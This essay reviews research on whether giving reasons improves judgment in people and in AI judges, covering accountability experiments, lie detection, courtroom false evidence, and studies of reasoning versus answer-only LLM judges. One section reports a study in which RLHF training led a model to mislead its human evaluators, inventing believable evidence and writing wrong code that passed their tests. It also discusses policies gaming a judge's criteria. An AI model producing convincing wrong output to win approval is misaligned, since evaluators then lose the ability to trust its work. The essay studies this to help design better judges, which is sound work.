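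One participant wrote that Robert's short relationships were a sign of emotional instability, which would harm his grades. Another decided that a cheerful person must be superficial. A third inferred that because Robert sometimes played sport, he had plenty of energy and would do well. Participants whose thoughts about the diluted evidence were more complex tended to make predictions closer to the average.

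Tetlock and Boettger raise a good objection to calling this an error. In ordinary conversation, people don't mention irrelevant things, so participants could reasonably assume that the experimenters had a reason for bringing up the tennis. This objection is a little weaker because the experimenters told participants in the instructions that the information might not be useful. It also doesn't help someone faced with details that nobody has selected for relevance, or that someone has selected to mislead.

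Considering all the information can therefore help people avoid fixating on the first piece of evidence in a murder trial, but it can make their predictions of grades worse when only one of the facts is useful.

### Answering for the method or for the result

Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) compared holding people accountable for their method (process accountability) with holding them accountable for the result (outcome accountability) when they judged other people's attitudes. Process accountability improved calibration, meaning that the probabilities participants gave more closely matched how often they were right. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates argue that outcome accountability gives people a reason to do well but no guidance on how.

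Other laboratory experiments mostly favour process accountability too, but Patil and colleagues doubt that the results apply well to real organisations. In most of these experiments, the process group didn't know what the experimenters considered a good method, so it was in effect answering to an audience with unknown views. The outcome group usually knew the standard, such as agreement with a statistical model. Many workplaces, by contrast, prescribe the method in detail, so the safest course for an employee is to follow it, even if it is a bad one.

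Siegel-Jacobs and Yates treated the two groups differently in other ways. The process group expected an interview about its methods, while the outcome group could earn a cash bonus. People who expect an interview may feel that someone values their thinking, and that feeling alone could improve their judgments.

Which kind of accountability works better may also depend on the task. Patil et al. report that de Langhe et al. (2011) found that outcome accountability worsened performance on simple analytical tasks but improved it on tasks that require people to take in many features as a whole. McMackin and Slovic found a similar split between estimating the length of a river and judging advertisements.

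### Ten months of forecasting

Most of these experiments lasted a single session, but accountability at work goes on for years, and its effects may change over that time. *Does accountability always work* (Roddel, 2021) describes research from the University of Notre Dame in which people found it hard to keep suppressing their biases from one decision to the next.

A much longer experiment ran in a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. From August 2014 to June 2015, 1,850 people gave probabilities for up to 137 world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The researchers gave the main groups the same training in good forecasting practice, then told them how they would be scored.

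The outcome group's score depended only on accuracy. Half of the process group's score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half came from trained forecasters outside the group, who rated how useful the group's written reasons were without seeing the probabilities. A mixed group received both kinds of score, weighted equally.

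The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score:

B = Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gives to outcome i, and oᵢ is 1 if that outcome happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0. Someone who gives 75% to the correct answer on a yes-or-no question scores 0.25² + 0.25², or 0.125.

When the researchers averaged the forecasts within each group, the outcome group scored 0.28, the mixed group 0.30 and the process group 0.33. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster would score 0.28 by giving 63% to the correct answer and 0.33 by giving it 59%. Among individual forecasters, the gap between the outcome and process groups was smaller and, on one of the two error measures, not statistically significant. The mixed group's individual forecasters did about as well as the outcome group's.

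Forecasters without any accountability did worst, at 0.41, but that comparison is weaker because they were recruited separately and had no training. Training made little difference in another comparison, however.

Individuals in the process and outcome groups were about equally accurate on the early questions, but the outcome group was more accurate on later ones. This helps reconcile the tournament with the laboratory results. In a single session, people have no results to learn from, so outcome accountability gives them only pressure. In the tournament, the outcome group received accuracy scores about three times a month. The process group could see how events turned out but received its accuracy scores only after the season ended. The outcome group's advantage may therefore have come partly from better feedback, and it might disappear on tasks where nobody finds out the right answer.

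Across all groups, forecasters who reported using the recommended practices more often were more accurate. But the group with the strongest incentive to use them was less accurate than the other two. This may be another case of Goodhart's law, since the practices now earned points.

Process accountability did make people's reasons more persuasive. Readers changed their forecasts 10.6% of the time after seeing the process group's reasons, compared with 9.9% for the mixed group and 8.2% for the outcome group. About 85% of these changes made the forecasts more accurate, and the average improvement was about the same whichever group had written the reasons.

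Outcome accountability has its own weaknesses. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes how Heinz paid managers bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year. The managers produced steady growth by shifting the timing of shipments and prepaying for services, at a cost to the company. Intelligence analysts could similarly improve their accuracy scores by making more predictions about easy questions.

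### Thinking differently or only speaking differently

Lerner and Tetlock distinguish between changing how people think and changing only what they say they think. In the second case, an employee who privately expects a project to fail may tell an enthusiastic boss that it will succeed.

The timing results are good evidence that accountability can change thinking. If it only made people speak more carefully, it should work just as well when they learn of it after seeing the evidence but before answering. It did not work as well in the murder trial or the personality predictions. Tetlock and Kim also found that accountability made predictions more accurate, which is hard to explain as a change in what people were willing to say, because speaking more carefully wouldn't help them predict a stranger's test answers.

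But accountability can change thinking without improving it. The students who inferred emotional instability from Robert's short relationships thought harder than the anonymous group. People who expected a liberal partner also changed what they wrote confidentially, apparently because they were preparing to agree with that partner.

A change in what people are willing to say can also look like better judgment. Tetlock and Mellers give the example of analysts who must decide which countries are secretly developing nuclear weapons, when the evidence on some countries is ambiguous. If their bosses punish them for missing a weapons programme, the analysts will start to report the ambiguous cases too. They will miss fewer programmes and wrongly accuse more countries, but they will be no better at telling which countries have a programme. A boss who counts only the missed programmes will think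 the analysts have improved.

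## What does the human evidence predict for AI judges facing outputs built to persuade?

Most of the experiments on reasons and accountability used honest material, such as the jams, the posters and the facts about Robert, which nobody designed to win a favourable verdict. Training, by contrast, pushes a policy to produce outputs that its judge rates highly. Experiments in which people face lies, false evidence or persuasive wrong answers are therefore a better guide, although few of them vary whether people have to give reasons.

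### Reasons and lie detection

People are poor at spotting lies even when they don't have to explain themselves. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), a meta-analysis covering 24,483 people, found that they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, so they tend to believe what they hear.

Albrechtsen (2007), in *Are intuitive responses more accurate at detecting deception than deliberative responses?*, asked some participants to give reasons for their verdict on whether a statement was a lie. Others did a distracting second task while watching the statement, and a control group did neither. Albrechtsen concluded that people detect lies more accurately by intuition than by deliberation.

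That fits the experiments on reasons analysis, but a similar finding did not replicate. *Unconscious processes improve lie detection* (2013) reported five experiments in which people detected lies better when a distraction stopped them from deliberating. Moi and Shanks (2015), in *Can lies be detected unconsciously?*, tried to reproduce this with 226 people and found no significant difference between judging immediately, after a distraction and after deliberating. Their participants deliberated silently, so stating reasons could still make judgments worse.

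Requiring reasons could do harm because many people hold false beliefs about how liars behave. For example, most people think that liars avoid eye contact, but Moi and Shanks note that avoiding eye contact doesn't predict lying. Someone who needs a reason for a verdict may well use such a cue. Stel, Schwarz and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection*, found that distrust made people worse at recognising truths, partly because they relied more on these false beliefs. A published commentary, *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, agrees that distrust has this effect but doubts that false cues explain it.

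Giving people a better criterion can help them detect lies. Across the three studies in *Does Biasing Nonverbal Information Deteriorate*, with 341 participants in total, people who judged statements only by how detailed they were were more accurate than people without guidance. But in *Arabic within culture forensic interviews*, only 23% of observers told to look for detail caught the deceptive interviewee, compared with 43% of those given no such instruction, perhaps because the interviewee gave enough detail to seem truthful.

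A stated criterion for detecting lies works only as long as liars fail to meet it. An AI judge that uses a written list of criteria has the same weakness, and a model trained against that judge makes thousands of scored attempts to meet the criteria.

### False evidence in court

Auditors and courtroom judges both hear from people with an interest in misleading them, and both have to document or justify their conclusions. Pantazi, Klein and Kissine (2020), in *Is justice blind or myopic?*, tested whether accountability helps in the courtroom. Seventy-one students heard reports of two armed robberies, with one voice reading true statements and another reading false ones. The students knew which voice to disregard. The false statements made one crime sound worse and the other milder.

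The students still judged the first defendant more harshly, by about 0.9 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Expecting to justify their judgments on video made no detectable difference, whether they learned of this before or after hearing the evidence. Those who learned of it beforehand were worse than the control group at remembering which statements were true. Each group had only 23 or 24 students, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. But the students showed no sign of the improvement Tetlock found when people read honest evidence in a murder case.

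Forty-two professional judges did the same task without the accountability instructions. On average, they proposed 2.3 years in prison for the defendant whose crime sounded worse and 1.2 years for the other. Pantazi and colleagues excluded 13 proposed sentences as outliers. All 13 were for the defendant with the lower average and were presumably long, so the true gap is probably smaller. More experienced judges resisted the false evidence no better than less experienced ones.

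An AI judge is in a harder position than these people in one respect, because a policy doesn't mark its false statements as false.

### People judging a model trained for approval

The closest human parallel to an AI judge that a model is being optimised against comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a language model against a reward model that imitates human ratings. Wen and colleagues showed people a model's outputs from before and after this kind of training and asked whether each was correct.

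In the reading task, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to read, run and test a program the model had written.

The rewards used in training imitated human judgment. For the reading task, one reward model was trained on people's ratings of similar arguments and another on ratings of general chat. For programming, a solution earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

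| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted, before training | Wrong outputs accepted, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, ratings of general chat | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The model's actual correctness barely improved. The false-positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase. The evaluators were also no less careful. They used the full three minutes on the reading task with both versions of the model, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

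After training, the model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less. Its wrong programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on tests they wrote themselves, and the programs often passed all of them. In one example, the evaluator's tests exposed the error in the untrained model's program, which passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, but missed the error in the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8%.

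*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, raises a serious objection to the reading results. They inspected the code and found that the reward models never saw the passage. The policy saw only a short extract, from which they estimate about 88% of questions were impossible to answer. Under those conditions, a policy can learn to write convincing answers but not correct ones.

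Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general chat reward but gave both models the full passage. They also used a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed at about 50%. When they cut the passage short again, the policy learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. So the newer model or the new prompt must account for part of the difference.

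Wen and colleagues reply that they deliberately withheld the passage to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or rerun the programming task. The policy's instructions in that task were cut short about a third of the time, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

The reading results are therefore weak evidence about RLHF in general. They are better evidence about cases where the judge supplying the reward can't check the facts and training makes wrong answers more convincing. They also can't show whether giving reasons protects people, because Wen and colleagues did not compare evaluators who gave reasons with evaluators who didn't.

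### Five predictions

The human evidence suggests five predictions about AI judges. The fairest way to test most of them is to build a reasoning judge and an answer-only judge on the same model and have them grade the same outputs.

1. Reasoning hurts where quality is hard to put into words. The reasoning judge should be worse at predicting, for example, which of two stories readers will prefer.
2. Reasoning helps where the judge can check claims. The reasoning judge should be more accurate on arithmetic, code and quotations from a document it can see. Its advantage on the quotations should shrink if it can no longer see the document.
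3. An output that supplies reasons can sway a judge that decides by stated reasons. If an experimenter adds a plausible but worthless justification to an output, its score should rise more with the reasoning judge.
4. Reasoning shaped to please a known audience inherits that audience's errors. If a judge learns to reason in ways that match a particular evaluator's verdicts, a policy trained on that judge should look better to that evaluator than to an independent one.
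5. An independent commitment before exposure protects the judge. A commit-first judge should accept fewer wrong outputs than a judge that writes just as much reasoning with the candidate in view.

The third prediction follows from the idea that giving reasons changes how much each feature counts. Suppose a judge's score is a weighted sum of features, and "cites evidence" has a weight of 0.2 for the answer-only judge and 0.5 for the reasoning judge. If a policy gains four points on that feature by inventing citations, its score rises by 0.8 with the answer-only judge and by 2 with the reasoning judge. If the reasoning judge looks up the citations and finds that they are false, the gain disappears. Written reasoning could therefore make a judge easier or harder to fool, depending on whether the judge checks the reasons it is given or only repeats them.

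The fifth prediction has the least support from the human experiments. In Tetlock's experiment, people who stated an opinion first did not drift towards their audience's politics, but they then mostly defended what they had said. An AI judge that commits to a wrong answer first may likewise reject a correct candidate. A fair test should therefore count the good outputs a judge rejects as well as the bad ones it accepts.

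*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) provides some related evidence from language models. It examined how they answer multiple-choice questions that require working out what other people think. The models often started from the options and looked for a way to justify one. Making them work out an answer before matching it to the options countered this, and wrong options misled them less. However, the models were answering questions, not judging someone else's work.

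### Does reasoning hurt models on the same tasks as people?

*Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on six tasks on which psychologists had found that thinking or explaining makes people perform worse. The models were tested with and without chain-of-thought, meaning written reasoning before the answer. The results below are all for GPT-4o, a leading model at the time.

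| Task | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising strings that follow a hidden grammar | 87.5% correct | 64.4% correct |
| Recognising a face | 64.0% correct | 51.2% correct |
| Learning labels that have exceptions | 2.9 passes needed | 12.5 passes needed |
| Spotting a logical inconsistency | 53.2% correct | 93.9% correct |
| Matching water levels in tilted glasses | 38% correct | 40% correct |
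| Choosing the best of four apartments | 80% correct | 87% correct |

The inconsistency result comes from one of three sets of sentences, and the apartment result from the easiest of three levels of difficulty.

Reasoning clearly hurt on three of the six tasks. In the grammar task, a model saw 15 strings of letters that followed a set of rules, then decided whether a new string followed them too. Seven of the eight models tested both ways did significantly worse when they reasoned, although some dropped by only about two points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about equally well either way. OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons, scored 57.7% on a subset where GPT-4o scored 94.0% without reasoning. Since these are different models, reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

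All six models tested on faces also scored lower when they reasoned, though the drop was not statistically significant for one of them.

The task with exceptions may be the most relevant to judges. A model learned to sort ten vehicles into two groups, with feedback after each guess. One feature predicted the right group 80% of the time, and the licence plate identified each vehicle exactly. When GPT-4o answered directly, it usually got all ten right by the second or third pass. When it reasoned first, it still averaged eight out of ten after 15 passes, apparently because it kept relying on the 80% rule. Telling it to match licence plates removed the disadvantage.

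A judge could similarly reason its way to a rule such as "answers with sources are better" and apply it in cases where the rule fails. Optimisation would then make such cases more common.

On the other three tasks, reasoning did not consistently make models worse. People without training in logic became worse at spotting inconsistent statements after explaining how both could be true. GPT-4o improved greatly at this when it reasoned, probably because its training data contained plenty of formal logic. But Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had the best score without reasoning, fell from 73.2% to 68.2% with it. Reasoning made no significant difference to any model on the tilted glasses task, where people do better by imagining the movement than by thinking in words.

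The apartment task is weak evidence about whether people and models are alike. Liu, Geng and colleagues suggest that models did well because they could reread every fact, while people had to rely on memory. But the human result comes from Dijksterhuis's research on unconscious thought, which later experiments failed to reproduce, so the human effect the models were compared with may not exist.

To check whether psychology had led them to unusual failures, Liu, Geng and colleagues compared their 50 results with 378 earlier comparisons of models with and without reasoning. They drew 100,000 random samples of 50 from the earlier results, and none had as large an average drop in performance. This is good evidence that these tasks are unusual, though the 50 results come from only six tasks and so are not independent.

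These models date from 2024, and newer ones may reason better. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) is a related test, not a replication, with 100 brainteasers. One asks whether to walk or sail to a dock 100 metres along the shore to get your boat repaired. Extended reasoning raised GPT-5.4's overall accuracy by 3.3 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 3.0. But it lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 26.7 points on questions about everyday physics, and Opus 4.6's by 20 points on questions with misleading wording. Each category has only five questions, so changing one answer can lower a model's score by 20 points.

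None of this work had models judge outputs built to persuade them. It makes the first prediction more plausible, because models that reason do make mistakes on some tasks that are hard to put into words. It also shows that a human result may not apply to a model with knowledge or memory that the people lacked.

### Where people and models differ

A person who gives no reasons can still think silently before answering, but an answer-only AI judge has much less opportunity to do so. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, so a judge that answers at once must do all its checking in the step that produces the verdict. Writing out its reasoning gives it more steps and lets it use earlier results in later ones. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) compares this to people solving a math problem in a notebook instead of in their heads.

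The added computation can greatly change a model's choices. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which models chose between gambles. They almost always made the rational choice when they used chain-of-thought, but without it they chose erratically and sometimes ignored the probabilities.

This complicates the first prediction, because both groups in the jam experiment could think about the jams, and only one had to explain its preferences. Comparing an AI judge that reasons aloud with one that only answers changes both the amount of computation and whether the judge must explain its verdict. Reasoning could distort a judge's preferences and still improve its score if the extra computation helps more than the distortion hurts. A cleaner experiment would let two judges write the same amount, with one reasoning freely and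 the other required to justify a preference.

Even where people and models both benefit from working step by step, the causes may differ. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) gave people and models a new word-analogy task and found that words with similar meanings interfered with both groups' performance, but they consider it unclear whether step-by-step thinking helps through similar principles in both.

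People also have reputations to protect. Ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) point out that accusing someone of lying can harm the accuser, particularly if the accusation is wrong, which may be one reason people are slow to do it. An AI judge has no friendships or job to lose when it calls an answer false or explains itself to a sceptical reader. Findings that depend on fear of embarrassment may therefore not apply to it.

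Training can produce a similar bias without any such motive. Ku and colleagues recommend starting from what a model's training rewarded. When GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time if it was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in its training text. A judge trained to match a particular evaluator's verdicts will tend to learn that evaluator's mistakes along with its good judgments. The fourth prediction requires only this kind of training, even if the judge doesn't care what anyone thinks of it.

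## Does reasoning make AI judges worse at matters of taste?

People often made worse judgments of jams and posters when they explained their preferences, so an AI judge that reasons aloud might also do worse where quality is hard to put into words. Reasoning does make some judges worse, mostly those that weren't trained to reason about the task. Judges that learn to reason through reinforcement learning can be better than answer-only judges at picking the preferred story. Part of the harm arises because reasoning pushes a judge to settle on a single score, which is a problem unrelated to taste.

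### Scoring with and without reasoning

A judge that scores outputs from 1 to 9 assigns a probability to each of the nine scores. Developers usually keep only the most probable score, but they can also average all nine, weighting each by its probability. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tests both methods on GPT-4o and three small open models, with and without a brief explanation before the score. It compares the results with known preferences from two benchmarks. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs of responses to chat, safety, mathematics and coding prompts. MT-Bench is a set of general questions, and the paper uses 1,132 pairs of responses to them on which all the human raters agreed.

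With the average score, the judges were more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. (A case is one judge scoring outputs either separately or side by side, on MT-Bench or on one of RewardBench's four parts.)

Reasoning was more useful when the judge had to name the better output without scoring either. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench.

| Judge | Scoring separately, with reasoning | Scoring separately, without | Naming the better one, with reasoning | Naming the better one, without |
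|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4% | 88.0% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.7% | 79.3% | 74.2% | 68.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.8% | 72.1% | 63.9% | 59.1% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.6% | 75.2% | 69.7% | 48.8% |

On MT-Bench, Prometheus-2-7B, a small model specialised in judging, named the better output 75.4% of the time with reasoning and 33.4% without, which is much worse than guessing. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two outputs requires a more powerful judge, so small models gain more from reasoning than they lose. Without reasoning, Prometheus reached 80.9% when it scored both outputs in the same reply, perhaps because writing the scores is itself an intermediate step.

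None of these results show that reasoning hurts judgments of taste in particular. When Llama-3.1-8B scored each output separately, removing the reasoning raised its accuracy by 6.8 points on ordinary chat and by 11.7 points on mathematics and code, where reasoning should help most.

### Sharpening

Wang and colleagues attribute much of the harm to what they call sharpening. Before it reasons, a judge may spread its probability across several scores. Once it has written one line of reasoning, it puts nearly all of that probability on the score the reasoning supports.

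Suppose that a judge gives a story a 40% chance of deserving a 6, a 35% chance of a 7 and a 25% chance of an 8. The average is

0.40 × 6 + 0.35 × 7 + 0.25 × 8 = 6.85

A slightly weaker story gets 55%, 30% and 15% for the same scores, which average 6.60. The averages rank the two stories correctly, but the most probable score is 6 for both, so a developer who keeps only that score sees a tie.

Now suppose the judge reasons first. It might praise the first story's vivid opening and then put nearly all of the probability on 8. If it had happened to notice a slow middle instead, it might have settled on 6. Averaging no longer helps much, because one score has nearly all of the probability. If the judge settles on each score as often as its original probabilities imply, the better story gets the higher score 40% of the time, gets the lower score 23% of the time, and ties otherwise. Counting a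 tie as half right, as Wang and colleagues do, gives an accuracy of 59% on this pair, compared with 100% for the original averages.

The judge could recover the lost information by reasoning many times and averaging the scores. With 16 separate explanations for each story, it would rank this pair correctly about 82% of the time. Wang and colleagues didn't test this. They also tried only one reasoning prompt per setting and didn't train any of the judges themselves.

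On the nine-point scale, reasoning reduced the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores for a RewardBench output from about 0.8 points to 0.3. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.5.

Most of the harm from reasoning appears to come from losing information in the judge's distribution of possible scores. When judges scored outputs separately on RewardBench, removing the reasoning raised accuracy by a mean of 6.5 points if the researchers used the average of that distribution, but by only 1.4 points if they used the most probable score. A developer who reads only the final score would therefore gain little accuracy from removing the reasoning, and would lose a little with GPT-4o.

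Whole-number scores discard information with or without reasoning. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a judge's scores contradicted its own head-to-head choices. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, using a finer scale and averaging the scores reduced these contradictions from 23.3% of pairs to 14.9%.

Sharpening can't explain every case in which extra steps reduce accuracy. In another experiment by Wang, Zhang and Choi, GPT-4o ranked several responses, either directly or after comparing every pair. On MT-Bench, it ordered 86.8% of pairs correctly when it ranked the responses directly and 83.7% when it compared pairs first. These figures use only the written ranking, not the probabilities behind it, so an answer-only judge can have an advantage even when nobody uses its graded scores.

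Sharpening also differs from the flattening that Wilson and Schooler described in students who rated every attribute of their courses. Flattening moves the scores of different options closer together, so a judge might give the two stories 6.75 and 6.70. Sharpening removes the spread in the scores a judge might give a single story, so the judge might appear confident even while giving the better story a 6 and the weaker one an 8.

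### Stories that Reddit readers preferred

Fiction is a more direct test of taste. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of stories that people wrote for the same prompt on the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, and treats the story with more upvotes as the better one. Every story had at least 10 upvotes, and the vote counts in each pair had to differ clearly. The winner also had to be the newer story, so it couldn't have won just by being visible for longer. Longer stories had won 65% of the time, so the researchers removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner. This left 2,480 pairs for testing and 43,827 for training.

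The best judges trained to answer immediately agreed with the voters on 78% of the test pairs, and conventional reward models did equally well. Judges trained to reason before answering reached 72%, slightly below Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which got 73% with no special training.

This looks like what the human experiments predicted, but the reasoning judges may have done worse because of their training rather than because they reasoned. They had learned by imitating explanations from GPT-4.1, which agreed with the voters on just 70.2% of pairs. Small models may also be bad at reasoning about fiction, since the reasoning judges improved with size, reaching about 74%, while the answer-only judges barely improved.

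The results for untrained judges don't settle the question, because Fein and colleagues told all of them to explain before choosing. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, scored 71.0%, and DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, scored 70.0%.

Most features of the judges' explanations had little to do with whether the verdict was right. The clearest exception was plot, as judges that discussed it were right 14.8% more often. Plot may be one of the easier parts of a story to put into words. When the researchers read 50 pairs themselves, they noticed that winning stories often had a twist or a clever joke, while many losing ones felt dry. A judge may find dryness harder to explain than a twist.

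Upvotes are an imperfect measure of quality, since people also vote for social reasons. Fein and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write new stories. A conventional reward model trained on the votes picked the best and worst of 64 stories for each prompt, and 46 people compared the two. They chose the top-ranked story 57% of the time and the bottom-ranked one 41% of the time, which is a weak preference for stories ranked so far apart.

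### Judges that learned to reason about writing

Raychev and colleagues found the opposite using LitBench's stories. At all five model sizes they tried, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the reasoning judges agreed with the reference labels more often than the answer-only judges did.

The training method seems to explain much of the difference from LitBench. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge gained far more from reinforcement learning than from imitating a larger model's reasoning. A third method, STaR, which trains a model on those of its own explanations that led to correct verdicts, raised accuracy by less than one point. A judge trained by imitation learns to sound like the larger model even when that model is wrong, while reinforcement learning doesn't tie the judge to another model's reasoning.

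Sharpening doesn't seem to have made these trained judges much less accurate. Taking a majority vote over 5 or 16 explanations improved their accuracy only modestly. If a lot of useful information had been lost in each explanation, combining 16 of them should have helped more.

There are two reasons for caution. The reference labels came from the gold evaluator, not directly from readers, so the judges were predicting another model's judgments. The answer-only judges also learned by imitating labels rather than by reinforcement learning, so the two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as in reasoning.

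Results from another trained judge also suggest that reasoning can help AI judges evaluate writing. *UniCreative* (2026) describes a judge that learns from preference data and writes its own criteria for each request. It reached 80.7% agreement on a benchmark where the best conventional reward models reached about 78% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 73.1%.

Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, report a larger advantage for reasoning, but it depends heavily on one judge. They built 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese. The texts in each pair were similar in length and free of obvious errors, so they differed mainly in style, originality and emotional effect. Conventional reward models averaged 52.7% accuracy, barely better than guessing. The reasoning judge RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B scored 81.8% in English. Ying and colleagues conclude from this that judging subjective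 quality may require intermediate reasoning.

Two other judges from the same RM-R1 series also reason first, but they scored only 56.8% and 62.5% in English. The best conventional reward model scored 62.6%. The two 7-billion-parameter reasoning judges differ by about as much as the gap that Ying and colleagues attribute to reasoning. Their results also list identical English scores for two conventional models in seven of the eight genres, so at least one set is probably a mistake.

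Among 14 general-purpose models not trained for this task, the ability to reason was almost uncorrelated with accuracy (r = 0.08). OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% in English at its high reasoning setting, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, a ByteDance model without extended reasoning, scored 68.7%. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how reasoning affects any one of them.

Reasoning itself therefore probably did not make LitBench's judges worse, since better-trained judges reason about the same kind of story and do well. A decisive experiment would train a reasoning judge and an answer-only judge on the same human labels with the same method, then average each judge's scores properly. None of these experiments does all of that.

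### Switching reasoning on and off

Many recent models let users switch reasoning off, so researchers can test the same model both ways. *How LLMs See Creativity* (Orwig and Beaty, 2026) tested three models this way, having them rate the creativity of 992 AI-generated images and 1,500 hand-drawn sketches on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows how strongly the models' ratings correlated with people's.

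| Model | Images, no reasoning | Images, reasoning | Sketches, no reasoning | Sketches, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.636 | 0.648 | 0.550 | 0.544 |
| GLM-5v Turbo | 0.572 | 0.570 | 0.462 | 0.444 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.637 | 0.562 | 0.535 | 0.470 |

Reasoning made little difference to Kimi and GLM but made Qwen worse on both sets. The models gave whole-number scores in both conditions, so losing graded scores can't explain Qwen's drop. The drop is therefore some of the best evidence that reasoning itself can distort a judge's taste.

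The models' written reasoning suggests how this could happen. A model's rating tended to be higher than the human one when more of its reasoning concerned visual polish, and lower when more of it concerned originality. Qwen devoted a larger share of its reasoning to polish than the other two models did. It may have given polish too much weight because polish is easy to describe, as students did with the easily explained merits of a cat poster. Three models are too few to test that idea, and a correlation can't show that writing about polish caused the higher ratings.

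AI judges can have one-sided preferences for other reasons too. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) varied whether the model writing a story reasoned, not whether the judge did. AI judges preferred the reasoning model's story in 98.3% of pairs, but people preferred it in only 55.2%, and people's preferences varied a lot from person to person. The AI judges also tended to score stories with shorter sentences higher, so their preference may partly reflect surface style.

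Research quality lies somewhere between taste and fact. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers had preferred. When the reasoning effort of Anthropic's Fable 5 was raised from its lowest setting to its highest, its accuracy rose from 48% to 60%, and from 46% to 58% when it scored one proposal at a time. None of the other four models in this comparison improved in both formats.

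With 92 pairs, a 12-point rise is about 11 extra correct answers, and each model's accuracy is uncertain by roughly 10 points either way. Every model in the experiment is a reasoning model, as one of the benchmark's developers points out in a discussion of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, so there is no answer-only judge to compare against. The experiment only shows how more reasoning affects a model that already reasons.

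More reasoning could plausibly help here because some disagreements about research are not matters of taste. The human researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs, and Baig and colleagues traced 17% to one person misreading the proposal and 9% to someone not knowing about earlier work. A more careful reader could avoid some of those mistakes. Another 21% arose because the researchers weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and it is less clear that thinking longer would help a judge predict those weights.

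Even at its highest effort, Fable 5 gave proposals too much credit for answering the question they had been written for, although it was instructed not to focus on that. Whether a proposal answers the question is easy to cite in a justification. When the researchers hid the question, models' accuracy rose by 17 points on pairs of proposals written for the same question, though there were only 18 such pairs.

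## Are reasoning judges harder to mislead with irrelevant cues and planted text?

On static tests, reasoning makes a small judge noticeably less swayed by irrelevant cues, such as the order of two responses or a claim that most people prefer one of them. Reasoning is a much less reliable defense against text that only looks like an answer or good evidence.

### Small judges with reasoning on and off

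Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested Qwen3 judges of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on RewardBench, with reasoning switched on and off. Each judge saw every pair of responses in both orders and picked the better response. The table shows each judge's accuracy without reasoning, then with it.

| Judge | Easy chat | Hard chat | Safety | Maths and code |
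|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 64.0% → 83.0% | 44.5% → 46.6% | 47.8% → 48.1% | 51.5% → 70.3% |
| 1.7B | 86.5% → 93.0% | 46.6% → 60.1% | 71.6% → 71.7% | 65.8% → 86.9% |
| 4B | 95.1% → 96.1% | 60.1% → 78.8% | 84.2% → 87.7% | 77.1% → 96.1% |

Averaged over the four parts, reasoning added about 10 points at every judge size. The gains in maths and code fit the prediction that reasoning helps most where a judge can check claims. The 4B judge was right only with reasoning on 16.6% of those pairs, and right only without it on 1.7%.

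The small judges that Wang, Zhang and Choi tested also gained from reasoning when they had to name the better response.

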